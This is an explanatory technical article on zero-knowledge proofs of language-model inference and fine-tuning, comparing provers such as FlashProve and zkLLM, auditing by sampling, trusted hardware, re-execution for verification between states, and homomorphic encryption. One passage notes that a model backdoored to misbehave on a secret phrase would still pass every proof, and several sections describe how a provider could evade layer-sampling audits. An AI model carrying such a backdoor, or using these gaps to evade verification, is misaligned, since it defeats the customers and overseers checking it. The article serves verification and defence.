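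According to Pogorelec, checking the proof for one request takes 21 seconds on one processor thread and 17 seconds on 24, so a customer gains little from a machine with more threads. The provider spends about 39 minutes committing to the weights before the first request, and that commitment lasts for about 16 million requests.

The rate of 110 tokens a second includes prompt tokens. In the main test, each proof showed that the committed model gave the highest score to a single output token, the one right after the prompt. In another test, the proof checked every token of the reply, and the proving time did not measurably change. Counting only those reply tokens, the rate was 39.1 a second, which would be consistent with replies of about 360 tokens in a window of 1,024.

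If an H100 costs $3 an hour, proving a million tokens of prompt and reply costs about $7.60, while running the model on them without a proof costs about 10 cents. The proof costs about $21 per million tokens if only the checked reply is counted.

The published slowdown of 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load, compares the prover only with prefill, the single parallel pass in which a model reads a prompt. A server running the model without proofs uses more GPU time per token to generate a reply than to read a prompt, so the slowdown for a request with a long reply should be below 72.

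FlashProve's limits would still rule out many ordinary uses. The prompt and reply together must fit in 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, while Meta designed Maverick for up to a million tokens. The tests also assumed greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token. Many services instead choose each token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen, and a provider would then also have to prove that it made the random choice honestly.

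Another problem is that the proof and the plain server used different arithmetic. The team took a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights and converted it to integers for the proof, while the plain server used 8-bit floating point. The two versions will sometimes give the highest score to different tokens, so a provider that served the floating-point version and proved the integer one couldn't prove some of its honest replies. To avoid this, it would have to serve the integer model, and the published slowdown doesn't include any loss of speed or quality from doing so.

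The provider sends the answer immediately, while separate hardware repeats the computation and generates a proof that arrives later. A customer can therefore act on a tampered answer minutes before the proof fails verification.

### Where FlashProve's speed comes from

Only one earlier system, the open-source VerInf, had proved a computation by Maverick. It took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof, which took another 17.7 hours to check on 20 processor cores. FlashProve proves a single request of about the same length in 58 seconds, nearly 900 times faster. Some of this gain comes from hardware, because VerInf ran on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer much weaker than an H100. FlashProve's proof is also about 5,000 times smaller, and proof size doesn't depend on the machine.

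Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, attributes the speed to three design choices, the first of which is to follow the model's sparsity. FlashProve's witness covers only the experts that ran and the evidence that the router picked the right ones. The proof hides which experts ran. A prover that processed all 400 billion weights for every token would handle about 24 times as many. Since ordinary inference skips the same experts, this choice mostly keeps the slowdown from getting worse and doesn't reduce it.

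The prover also keeps the weights, about 232 gigabytes, in the host computer's memory and loads them into the GPU one segment at a time. This lets a provider prove a very large model on a single 80-gigabyte GPU with about 290 gigabytes of host memory. But loading takes time and would be wasteful for one short request.

The remaining choice, batching, makes up for this. All the requests in a batch share the data that the prover uses to open the weight commitment, and the GPU works on parts of several proofs at once. One request takes 58 seconds and a batch of 24 takes 223. A straight line through those two timings gives about 51 seconds of fixed work per batch, presumably mostly loading the weights and opening their commitment, plus 7 seconds per request. The line predicts 510 seconds for a batch of 64, which is fairly close to the 531 seconds calculated from Razzaq's rate of 123 tokens a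 second for that size.

Batching raised the proving speed about sixfold, from 17.6 to 110 tokens a second, but larger batches can't add much more. Even with no fixed overhead, 7 seconds per request would limit the rate to about 143 tokens a second. The developers also describe batches of 64 as unreliable on 80-gigabyte cards. To reduce the slowdown much further, they would have to cut the work for each request or use better hardware. With batching, each customer in a group of 24 also waits almost four minutes for a proof instead of about one.

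### Attestable

In August 2026, three months before FlashProve, a start-up called Attestable announced $20 million in funding and a prover for large language models. The company reported 53 tokens a second on one H100 for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model with 31 billion weights. Xia and colleagues report that Attestable's proofs are 4.4 to 7.9 megabytes, less than half the size of FlashProve's.

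Attestable's conditions differ from FlashProve's. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Attestable calls its benchmarks alpha results, limits the window to 16,000 tokens, and requires integer matrix multiplications. Attestable describes both restrictions as temporary. Its speed figure is for one long sequence, not a batch of short ones.

The two systems look closer in speed after adjusting for model size. In a linear layer, each weight takes part in one multiplication per token, so multiplying tokens per second by the weights used per token gives roughly the number of multiplications the prover covers each second. This is about 1.9 trillion for FlashProve (110 × 17 billion) and 1.6 trillion for Attestable (53 × 31 billion), assuming Attestable's model is dense, with every weight acting on every token. Attestable reached this speed without a batch, but its sequence of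 16,000 tokens spreads the fixed work over nearly as many tokens as a FlashProve batch of about 24,600.

Outsiders have had little information for testing Attestable's figures. As of 12 August, noze had found no public description of the proof system and no code. In November, Xia and colleagues cited only a company blog post. Attestable's claimed speed is more plausible because FlashProve, a published system, is about as fast on the same chip. But the similar speed doesn't show whether Attestable's proofs are sound, which depends on a protocol that outsiders would need to read.

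### The path from 2024

zkLLM, published in 2024, showed that a GPU could prove a forward pass of a large language model. Its developers reported 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, on one A100, the generation of Nvidia chip before the H100. The proof was under 200 kilobytes.

They gave no matching time for a plain run, but operation counts provide an estimate. A typical model of this size has 40 layers and represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. Its linear layers use each weight once per token. Attention compares every token with every other and then mixes their values, which takes two further matrix products per layer:

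Linear layers: 13 billion × 2,048 = 26.6 trillion multiplications

Attention: 40 × 2 × 2,048² × 5,120 = 1.7 trillion multiplications

Total: 28.3 trillion multiplications

Nvidia's quoted peak for the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic is equivalent to 156 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second. No program sustains that peak, but half that rate is a reasonable assumption for processing a long prompt. The timings by Xia and colleagues for a 7-billion-weight model also imply about half.

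Plain run at half of peak: 28.3 ÷ 78 = 0.36 seconds

Slowdown in GPU time: 803 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 2,200

At full peak speed the plain run would take 0.18 seconds and the slowdown would be about 4,400.

The comparison with the newer systems is fairer if the H100 is also assumed to run at half its 16-bit peak, or about 247 trillion multiplications a second. The slowdown is then about 130 times for FlashProve and 150 times for Attestable. The estimate for FlashProve is higher than the measured 72 because the actual server ran at only about half the assumed speed. On this measure, the slowdown fell by a factor of about 17 between zkLLM and FlashProve. The number of multiplications proved per second rose by a factor of over 50, but a factor of about three came from the newer chip, which also speeds up plain runs.

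When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM's public code, it was slower than its developers had reported. Proving all 32 layers of a 7-billion-weight model would have taken about 25 minutes, nearly twice the published time for a model almost twice as large. They used a later version of the code and a slower variant of the A100. This version also did not tie the proof to the values of the weights, so the proof still passed when they changed the weights. The code therefore lacks a check that any customer would need, and an extra check usually makes proving slower.

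zkGPT, by Qu and colleagues, proves a forward pass of GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million weights, in 21.8 seconds on a server processor without a GPU. Xia and colleagues infer that the input was 32 tokens, which works out to 0.68 seconds per token.

DeepProve's developers reported proving whole generated answers at up to 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a Google model with 270 million weights, again on ordinary processors. Xia and colleagues repeated one of the Gemma tests and measured 57 tokens a minute, close to the published 64. But the 57 and 64 figures both appear to leave out the time to run the quantised model and record the witness. On Xia and colleagues' machine, those steps took two-thirds of the 1,615 seconds needed for 512 tokens, and including them lowers the rate to 19 tokens a minute. Another prover, zkAgent, takes about 0.3 seconds per generated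 token for GPT-2.

The available figures for NanoZK, a 2026 system, concern the verifier. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) lists 24 milliseconds to check one layer, and proofs about 70 times smaller than those of EZKL, a general-purpose tool that turns machine-learning models into proof circuits. The slowdown depends on how long the prover takes, which neither figure measures.

### Proving fine-tuning

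A company may also want to prove how it trained a model, for example that it fine-tuned the model on a customer's data and nothing else. VeriLoRA does this for low-rank adaptation, a common, low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small extra matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each proof covers one training step, which consists of a forward pass, a backward pass that computes how to adjust the extra matrices, and the adjustment itself.

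VeriLoRA reports that proving one fine-tuning step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as running the step without a proof. Proving a short run of 1,000 steps would take between a day and a half and three days on one GPU.

Xia and colleagues measured similar proving times but reported much higher ratios. For a 7-billion-weight model, they report that proving a training step takes 5,000 times as long as running it at 64 tokens, and 11,100 times as long at 2,048. The second ratio can't be right for a whole step. The proof took 253 seconds, so a ratio of 11,100 implies a plain step of 0.023 seconds. The forward and backward passes each use every weight once per token, so the step requires 2 × 7 billion × 2,048, or about 29 trillion multiplications. Even at peak speed, an A100 needs 0.18 seconds for that. The plain time in the ratio may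 therefore cover only one of the model's 32 layers. With a plain step of 0.18 to 0.37 seconds, the slowdown would be about 700 to 1,400, in line with the developers' figure.

Another system, VFT, has a reported time of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs and can combine the proofs for a whole training run into one certificate. Its developers do not state the model's size, so the speed is hard to interpret.

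### Where the time goes

Xia and colleagues timed six provers to find out which parts of proving take the most time, using categories such as building the witness, sumchecks, lookups, commitments and openings. They measured zkLLM and DeepProve on inference, VeriLoRA on fine-tuning, and two general-purpose provers, Expander and ZKTorch, on single pieces of a network. The sixth, VeriDP, proves that a training step protected the privacy of the training data. The table shows each category's share of the proving time for five of the six.

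| Prover and test | Building the witness | Commitments and openings | Other large shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 7B weights, 1,024 tokens | 32% | 36% (openings) | – |
| zkLLM, 7B weights, 2,048 tokens | 44% | 26% (openings) | – |
| VeriLoRA, 7B weights, 64 tokens | 4% | 47% (openings) | Lookups, 27–39% across tests |
| VeriLoRA, 7B weights, 2,048 tokens | 16% | 26% (openings) | Lookups, 27–39% across tests |
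| DeepProve, 270M weights, on a GPU | 3–19% | 18–25% commitments, 5–9% openings | Sumchecks mixed with lookups, 45–63% |
| ZKTorch, two-layer block | 14% | 56% (commitments) | – |
| Expander, one transformer block | About 0% | 2–6% | Sumchecks, 80–85% |

VeriLoRA takes about 11.5 seconds to open the fixed weights of the 7-billion-weight model, regardless of the length of the text, so this step's share of the proving time falls from 30% at 64 tokens to less than 5% at 2,048.

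As in FlashProve, the fixed overhead matters less for long texts and large batches. But very long texts eventually become slow to prove because of the attention witness. FlashProve's tests stop at 1,024 tokens, too few to show how quickly its slowdown would rise.

Too little memory can make a proof impossible. Proving one VeriLoRA step for a 13-billion-weight model at 2,048 tokens takes at least 45 gigabytes, so it doesn't fit on a 40-gigabyte A100. On the 80-gigabyte version, it finishes in 327 seconds. It fits there only because the prover works on one layer at a time. For the 7-billion-weight model, the memory allocated across all the layers adds up to about 2.9 terabytes.

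DeepProve needs a lot of memory to prove even a small model. For one with 270 million weights, it used 60 gigabytes of host memory for 64 tokens and 260 gigabytes for 1,024. When Xia and colleagues tried it on a model with 7 billion weights, it failed in every configuration. In their measurements, moving data between the host and the GPU never took more than 8% of the proving time.

Setup time can also matter when a provider proves only a few requests. DeepProve took 295 to 460 seconds to prepare a model, longer than the 270 seconds it needed to prove a 64-token text. That time is negligible when a provider reuses the setup for thousands of requests, but significant for an auditor who wants a single proof.

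Xia and colleagues made four ordinary software changes to zkLLM, one after another, and the time for one layer fell only from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and no longer writing intermediate values to disk saved 1.3. A supposedly faster method for the openings added 1.3 seconds. Building the witness in integer arithmetic added another 2.2 seconds on one server, although the same change had saved 4.8 seconds on another. These were only four changes to one prover, so they don't show how much better software could help. FlashProve's gain over VerInf suggests that redesigning a prover can speed it up far more than changes like these.

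### Comparing the systems

The table compares the main systems. The multiplications column leaves out attention and counts each weight once per token, or twice for VeriLoRA because of the backward pass.

| System | Model and length | Hardware | Tokens per second | Multiplications proved per second | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 17B active weights, 1,024 tokens | One H100 | 110 | 1.9 trillion | 72–94, measured against prefill |
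| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31B weights, 16,000 tokens | One H100 | 53 | 1.6 trillion | About 150, estimated |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 17B active weights, 1,000 tokens | DGX Spark | 0.02 | 0.3 billion | Not known |
| zkLLM | 13B weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 2.6 | 33 billion | About 2,200, estimated |
| VeriLoRA | Fine-tuning step, 7B weights, 2,048 tokens | One A100 | 8 | 110 billion | About 1,000, from its developers |
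| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270M weights, varying lengths | Server processor | 1.4 | 0.4 billion | 24 to about 1,000, from its developers |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124M weights, about 32 tokens | Server processor | 1.5 | 0.2 billion | Not known |

No single column is enough to rank the systems fairly. zkGPT proves more than half as many tokens per second as zkLLM, but on a model about a hundred times smaller. The multiplications column adjusts for model size, but it still compares server processors with GPUs that have far more computing power. It also leaves out lookups, which take a larger share of the work in small models.

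The slowdown column has the opposite weakness, because a prover's ratio can be low when the plain computation was slow. DeepProve's ratio of 24 is lower than FlashProve's 72, yet FlashProve proves thousands of times as many multiplications per second. VeriDP's ratio was only 92 in one test, on a model with 17 parameters. A plain step that small spends most of its time on software overhead and very little on computation.

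The proofs also differ. FlashProve's rate is for a full batch and a single-message proof that hides the weights. zkLLM's public code needs a live verifier and doesn't check the weights' values, and DeepProve's rate probably leaves out the witness. The systems also use different security levels and number formats. For these reasons, Xia and colleagues decline to rank them. They propose that developers test their provers on a shared set of models, input lengths and training steps.

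## What does a valid proof establish, and when is a cheaper check enough?

The extra GPU time gives the customer strong evidence only that the integer version of this network, using weights that match the published fingerprint, turns the token sequence *x* into the output *y*.

Each term needs an exact definition. "This network" means a public specification of the layers, scale factors, rounding rules and lookup tables. The sequence *x* must include any hidden instructions the provider puts before the customer's question, because the network reads those too. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, add that a public registry should fix the version of the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for picking the next token and the version of the proving software. If the specification leaves any of these open, the provider can change it and the proof will still pass.

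### What does not follow

The proof shows that the committed weights gave the answer, not that the answer is true. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its provider can still produce a valid proof for that answer.

A valid proof also doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone trained the model to misbehave whenever a secret phrase appears, the misbehavior would pass every check, because the weights do produce that output. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) explicitly excludes attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead it.

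A fingerprint also commits a company to "particular weights, not a marketing name", as Lim and Yong put it. A company could publish the fingerprint of its small model under the name of its large one, and every proof would still pass. With an open model, anyone can check for this by quantising the public weights in the same way and comparing fingerprints, provided the company discloses any randomness it added. With a secret model, the customer has to rely on someone who has inspected or tested it.

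A valid proof covers only one computation and gives no information about what else the data centre runs. The provider may run a second model on the same question, or serve other customers from a different model and send them no proofs. Even the answer may have come from an earlier floating-point run that the proof doesn't cover. This doesn't matter to a customer who only wants the committed model's output, but it does matter to a government that wants to know which models a company is running.

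### Tying test results to a fingerprint

An auditor can partly connect a model's identity to its behaviour by testing the model behind a particular fingerprint. The auditor chooses the test questions only after the developer publishes the fingerprint. The developer returns answers with proofs, and the auditor publishes the score next to the fingerprint. A customer who later receives a proof against the same fingerprint knows that the tested weights produced the reply. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKS* proposed an early version in 2024, in which a developer packages proofs of a model's outputs on a test set into a certificate that others can check.

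*zkLLMPoT*, from October 2026, also includes the scoring in the proof. The auditor first fixes an objective and a range of acceptable scores. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the test texts, so the developer can't tune the model to the test. The developer then proves the score that the weights achieve on those texts.

The usual objective is the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts each next token of a text. The same calculation serves other objectives. The difference in loss between two sets of texts can serve as a fairness check, and an unusually low loss on one document suggests that the model memorised it. For a safety check, the auditor can measure the loss on refusals to find the probability the model assigns to a given refusal, though this is weaker evidence than the replies the model would generate itself.

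Producing a proof for a text of 512 tokens reportedly takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking a proof takes less than half a second, and the proofs for the smaller models are 17 to 20 megabytes. These times are sums of separate benchmarks, one for each kind of operation, run on made-up data with the right dimensions, and some of the times for non-linear steps are interpolated. Nobody has yet reported the time for one complete proof of a real model, and it could be longer. At the published rate, a test with 1,000 such texts would take about 36 hours of GPU time for the 13-billion-weight model, which is practical for an audit done once per model.

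zkLLMPoT takes little compute because it doesn't prove the training. Kaizen, which does, needs 882 seconds for each training step of an image model with only 10 million weights. Without a proof of training, a zkLLMPoT certificate can't show what data the model's developer used or how the model reached its score. zkLLMPoT's developers warn against reading the certificate as a general guarantee of a model's safety, origin or suitability. It applies only to the auditor's texts, and the model could behave differently on others.

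### When the deployed model differs from the tested one

A test result carries over to a deployed model only if the tested and deployed models compute the same function. Providers often quantise a model again before deployment to save memory, which changes the weights and therefore their fingerprint. A customer would notice the new fingerprint but wouldn't know how much the model's behaviour had changed.

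Lim and Yong measured how much integer arithmetic can change a model's output. In their first attempt to prove the computation of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, they kept only 12 bits for the values that pass from layer to layer, and the model produced nonsense. A proof of that output would still have been valid. With about 24 bits, the integer model picked the same next token as the floating-point original at about 85% of 334,705 positions in a standard test text. If disagreements were independent, the two models would write the same 20-token reply only about 4% of the time. Many of the differences may be harmless, since both tokens could fit the sentence equally well. But an auditor who tests the floating-point model can't assume that its score applies to the integer one. It is safest to test, prove and serve the same integer model.

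A valid proof may also fail to show that the provider sampled tokens at random. Suppose the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The provider draws a number between 0 and 1, and 0.62 selects the second token because it falls between 0.5 and 0.8. If the provider draws the number privately, it can pick whichever token it likes and then claim a matching number. The proof would show only that the model gave that token a nonzero probability. Over a long reply, a dishonest provider could use this freedom to steer the text substantially.

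To prevent it, the provider can commit to a secret seed in advance, and the customer can send a random number with the question. A hash of the seed and the number then determines every draw, so neither side controls the result. The provider can include the hash in the proof.

The auditor also has to test the model with the same sampling rule that the service will use for customers. If the model always picks the most likely token during the test, a harmful reply with a probability of 1 in 100 never appears. A service that samples at random would give that reply about 10,000 times in a million identical requests.

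### Errors in the proof system

Everything so far assumes that the proof system works. Lim and Yong distinguish two ways it could fail. The equations may not describe the intended network, or a cheating prover may be able to prove false equations. Testing with honest proofs reveals neither problem, because an honest prover never tries to exploit a gap.

The missing range check and the zkLLM code that accepted altered weights, both described earlier, are faults in the equations. Lim and Yong report a subtler case in their own prover, whose check on normalisation accepts any result within an error margin. They have not proved that every result in the margin leads to the same output token, so a dishonest provider might be able to use the margin to change which token is chosen when two score almost equally.

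The security of some systems also depends on how their public parameters were generated. Lim and Yong's commitment scheme starts from a secret number, and anyone who keeps that number can forge openings. Developers normally hold a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness, which keeps the secret safe as long as at least one of them deletes their share. For their benchmarks, Lim and Yong generated the parameters on their own machine, which is fine for measuring speed but would let them forge proofs in a real service. Commitments that rely only on hash functions avoid this problem.

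The Fiat–Shamir transform, which turns an interactive proof into a single message, can fail too. Security arguments for it usually treat the hash function as a source of truly random challenges. In 2025 cryptographers showed that this assumption can fail for GKR-style proofs. They built a program for which a prover could produce a convincing proof of a false result, even though the interactive version of the proof was sound. The attack only works if the program computes the proof's own hash function, so that it can compute the challenges in advance. Ordinary neural networks don't do this, and the result is not an attack on proofs of inference, but a verifier should be wary of an unusual circuit that the prover designed.

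FlashProve's developers tried to rule out many such errors with Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. According to Pogorelec, they used it to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. Customers would normally use a faster verifier in C++, which gave the same result as the Lean one on every test proof.

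The developers do not promise that their paper, the Lean protocol and the running code describe the same system. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the right properties. Agreement between the Lean and C++ verifiers on test proofs is also limited evidence, because an attacker would look for a malformed proof outside the test set that only the C++ verifier accepts. A customer with a lot at stake could guard against this by running the slow Lean verifier on the same proof.

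The prover has not been formally proved correct. A bug in it can't make a false statement pass, because the verifier would reject the bad proof, but it could leak the weights, for example by causing the prover to reuse its random numbers.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives similar advice about Lean proofs in general. These proofs carry important information, but when AI wrote the code, a reader should run some tests before relying on it. Lean has had a bug that affected soundness.

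Formal proofs can also give new work an extra check before peer review. Dalal, a researcher at Succinct, used Anthropic's model Claude to write Lean proofs for VEIL, the tool that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments that had not yet been peer reviewed. The Lean proofs gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal does not consider them a substitute for thorough review. Most proof systems have had no such check. Offchain Labs, a company that develops blockchain software, notes that zero-knowledge systems often rely on assumptions that nobody has formally verified.

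### Cheaper checks and whom they require one to trust

A customer who is willing to trust someone, or to accept a chance of missing an error, can get a much cheaper check.

| Check | What the customer has to trust | Who needs the weights | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof of every reply | The cryptography, the equations and the verifier's code | Provider | About 70 times the plain run or more |
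| Trusted execution environment | The chip's maker and the security of the chip | Provider | About 15% |
| Repeated execution | At least one honest party among those who repeat it | Everyone who repeats it | One run per repeated request |
| Activation fingerprints | Whoever repeats the run, and a statistical threshold | Whoever repeats the run | One run per checked request |
| Proofs of randomly sampled layers | The cryptography and the source of random choices | Provider | A fraction of a full proof |

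A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip. The chip hashes the code it loads and signs that hash, along with hashes of the question and the answer, using a key that only the chip holds. The customer checks the signature against the chip maker's public key. *Optimistic TEE-Rollups* (Chan, Ding and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown on an H100 at about 15%. But an attacker with access to the chip may be able to extract its secrets by measuring side effects such as timing. Foreshadow, an attack from 2018, extracted signing keys from Intel chips, and whoever holds such a key can sign false reports.

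Chan and colleagues, who work for the company DGrid AI, propose to back up the chip with zero-knowledge proofs of up to 1% of requests, chosen at random. They estimate from simulations that the service would keep 99% of its normal throughput. This is possible only if separate hardware generates the proofs. Proving 1% of requests adds 72% to the total GPU time at FlashProve's 72-fold slowdown, and more than 1,000% at the slowdown of over 1,000-fold that Chan and colleagues assume. To limit the added GPU time to 1% with FlashProve, a provider could prove at most one request in 7,200.

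In repeated execution, other parties run the same model and compare results. If two of them disagree, they compare their values halfway through the network, then halfway through the half that contains the first difference, and so on until they find the first layer on which they differ. This takes seven comparisons in a network with 80 layers, and a referee then recomputes only that layer. Xia and colleagues note that one honest party is enough. But a customer can't carry out the check alone, and everyone who repeats the run sees the weights and usually the question, so the method suits open models much better than secret ones.

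*VeriLLM* (2025) reduces the work by repeating only parts of each run. The provider commits to the values inside the network, a public random function selects positions, and verifiers recompute the values there. They use a zero-knowledge proof only if a dispute remains.

Activation fingerprints are short summaries of the values inside the network. A verifier runs the network itself and compares its fingerprints with the provider's. Two machines that run the same network correctly may round differently, so the verifier has to accept differences below some threshold, and a provider whose changes stay below it will pass. *DiFR* describes a version that uses random projections, which are sums of the internal values with random weights.

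It also describes a check that uses only the output tokens. If the provider and the verifier share the random seed, the verifier can predict nearly every token of an honest reply. The check distinguished providers using 4-bit weights from honest ones almost perfectly within 300 output tokens, with no extra work for the provider. When the provider always picks the most likely token, the check doesn't need the provider's cooperation. For a customer of an open model who mainly suspects hidden quantisation, this check is probably a better choice than a zero-knowledge proof.

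### Proving only some of the layers

Lim and Yong still use cryptographic proofs, but for only part of the network. They divide it into chunks of about half a layer, and the provider commits to the values at every boundary between chunks. After the provider commits, a random challenge selects which chunks it must prove. The provider also always proves the first and last chunks, which ties the proof to the actual question and answer.

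Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, has 163 chunks. Lim and Yong report one run, in which they proved the two end chunks and three random inner chunks in 1,259 seconds, for a context of just eight tokens. Checking the proof took 46 seconds. If one of the 161 inner chunks is false, three random picks have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of including it.

A provider could exploit this by altering the values at one point in the network and computing the rest honestly. Only one chunk would then be false, even though the answer could be completely different. In a full proof, sumcheck and error-correcting codes spread any single error so widely that random checks almost always find it, but here the error stays in one chunk.

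Random checks are much more likely to catch a provider that wants to save money. If it skipped half of the chunks, about 80 would be false, and three random picks would include at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

Proving a random sample of layers is a good defence against a provider that skips much of the computation, but a poor one against a provider that alters a small part of it. In Lim and Yong's measurements on TinyLlama, proving five random chunks and the two ends took 22% as long as proving all 47 chunks. In the same time, the provider could fully prove a random 22% of requests, which would catch any kind of cheating 22% of the time. Sampling layers has a 97% chance of catching a provider that skips half the chunks, but only an 11% chance of catching one that alters a single chunk.

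The random choice must also be outside the provider's control. If a hash of the commitments determines the sample, the provider can alter one boundary and try again until the sample misses the false chunks. On GPT-2 each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds, and with three samples from 161 chunks, the first attempt usually misses the false ones. Lim and Yong therefore recommend a random number that the auditor supplies after the provider has registered its commitments. The auditor also has to treat a refusal to answer as a failure, since a provider might refuse when the sample includes a false chunk.

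If a verifier checks the most important layers instead of random ones, a provider who knows which layers those are can still cheat in the others. Wang ranks the layers of GPT-2 by how strongly they affect the output, and finds that the top half accounts for 65% of the total effect, compared with 54% for a random half. Wang presents the ranking as a way to save effort and notes that full soundness still requires checking every layer.

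### How many samples are enough?

The same reasoning applies to whole requests. Suppose a provider keeps a record of every request, and a fraction *f* of the records is false. An auditor who checks *k* random records misses all the false ones with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ, so

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of the records are false and an auditor checks a random sample of 300, the chance of missing every false record is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the chance of catching at least one is about 95%. If a fraction *f* of the records is false, the auditor needs to check about 3/*f* of them for the same chance of detection, which is about 3,000 records when 0.1% are false.

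A sample of 300 works about as well for a hundred million records as for a hundred thousand, so checking even a very large set can take little work. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) audit a small fraction of a provider's requests to look for substituted models, hidden quantisation and charges for too many tokens.

But sampling works only against repeated cheating. If one record in a million is false, checking 300 sampled records has a 0.03% chance of finding it. An audit of other people's requests gives little protection to a patient who receives one altered medical answer, who would need a proof of that particular reply.

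The formula also assumes that checking a false record always exposes it. If the auditor proves only three random chunks of each Llama 2 70B record and each false record has one false chunk, the chance of detection with 300 samples falls from 95% to about 5%. Reaching 95% would take about 16,000 samples. Packing several requests into one proof also weakens the audit, because they all share a single random draw. Lim and Yong packed twelve requests together, which cut the proving time from 99 to 15 seconds per request.

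The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the penalty. A provider that gains *G* from undetected cheating and loses *L* when caught loses on average if the chance of detection times *L* exceeds the chance of escape times *G*. With a 1% chance of detection, the penalty has to be more than 99 times the gain.

### Why a design for rival states starts with re-execution

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. States that agreed to such rules would face a harder problem than a customer does, because each would want to know everything the other's data centres were running.

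*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, sketches a system for this case. Devices on the network cables record the data entering and leaving the AI servers. The inspecting state receives only hashes of these records, while the operator keeps the originals. The inspecting state later picks records at random, and the operator has to enter them into a secure facility with no outside connection. Computers there rerun the workloads, compare the results with the records and release only the information that both states agreed in advance to disclose.

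Cankaya rejects trusted execution environments as the basis for such a system because neither state can be sure that a government hasn't tampered with the chips or obtained the maker's keys. The proposal instead has several computers from different supply chains repeat each calculation, while guards and sensors monitor the site. Zero-knowledge proofs are the second option, for use "if and when they mature and become a better choice".

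The main reason is time. Cankaya wants a system that states could install within weeks or months on existing AI hardware, without relying on new and unproven technology. It should also cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. In a data centre that handles a million similar requests a day, extra computers with 1% of its capacity could repeat 10,000 requests or, at FlashProve's slowdown, prove about 140. By the sampling formula, 10,000 checks would have a 95% chance of detecting a falsification rate of 0.03%, while 140 would have the same chance only at rates above about 2%.

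Re-execution can also cover training, long texts and ordinary floating-point models, whereas FlashProve handles only short requests to an integer model. Researchers are trying to extend the proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab that want to prove how much computation a training run used.

Random checks make sense here because a state that breaks the agreement wants to keep it secret, so it has to escape detection in every check. But a mismatch might also come from a software bug or a memory error, so the two states would need an agreed procedure for investigating mismatches before either accused the other of cheating.

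If proofs took little enough computation, the operator could generate them on its own machines, and the design would no longer need its most delicate part, the facility that handles one state's secrets on computers the other state trusts. The states would still need the network recorders and physical inspections, because a proof about a recorded workload can't reveal an unrecorded one. Because the operator commits to its records from the start, inspectors could also demand proofs about old records years later. Cankaya points out that anyone who forges records today would have to make forgeries that can survive those future proofs.

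## How does homomorphic encryption run a network on encrypted data?

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), unlike with zero-knowledge proofs, the provider never sees the customer's question.

### Encryption with small errors

The main FHE schemes for neural networks rely on learning with errors, a problem that Oded Regev introduced in 2005. The task is to find a list of secret numbers from many linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong.

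A toy version has one secret number, 17, and does its arithmetic modulo 1000. Messages are digits from 0 to 9, and a scale of 100 leaves room below each digit for a small error. To encrypt a message *m*, the customer picks a random number *a* and a small error *e*, the noise, and computes

b = 17a + 100m + e modulo 1000

The encrypted message, or ciphertext, is the pair (*a*, *b*). Suppose the message is 3, *a* is 123 and the noise is 4. Then 17 × 123 = 2,091, which is 91 modulo 1000, so *b* is 91 + 300 + 4 = 395 and the ciphertext is (123, 395). To decrypt it, the customer subtracts 17*a* from *b* modulo 1000, which gives 304, and rounds to 300, which represents the message 3. Encrypting 4 the same way, with *a* = 250 and noise −3, gives (250, 647).

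Without the noise, anyone who knew enough messages and their ciphertexts could find the secret by solving linear equations. The noise adds errors that build up as an attacker combines equations, and nobody knows an efficient way to recover a long secret. The toy scheme is not secure because an attacker can try all 1,000 possible secrets, so real schemes use hundreds or thousands of secret numbers.

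### Computing on ciphertexts

To add two messages, the provider adds their ciphertexts. The sum of (123, 395) and (250, 647) is (373, 42) modulo 1000. The customer computes 42 − 17 × 373, which is 701 modulo 1000, and rounds to get 7. Doubling the first ciphertext gives (246, 790), which decrypts to 608, or 6 after rounding. The noise has also doubled, from 4 to 8.

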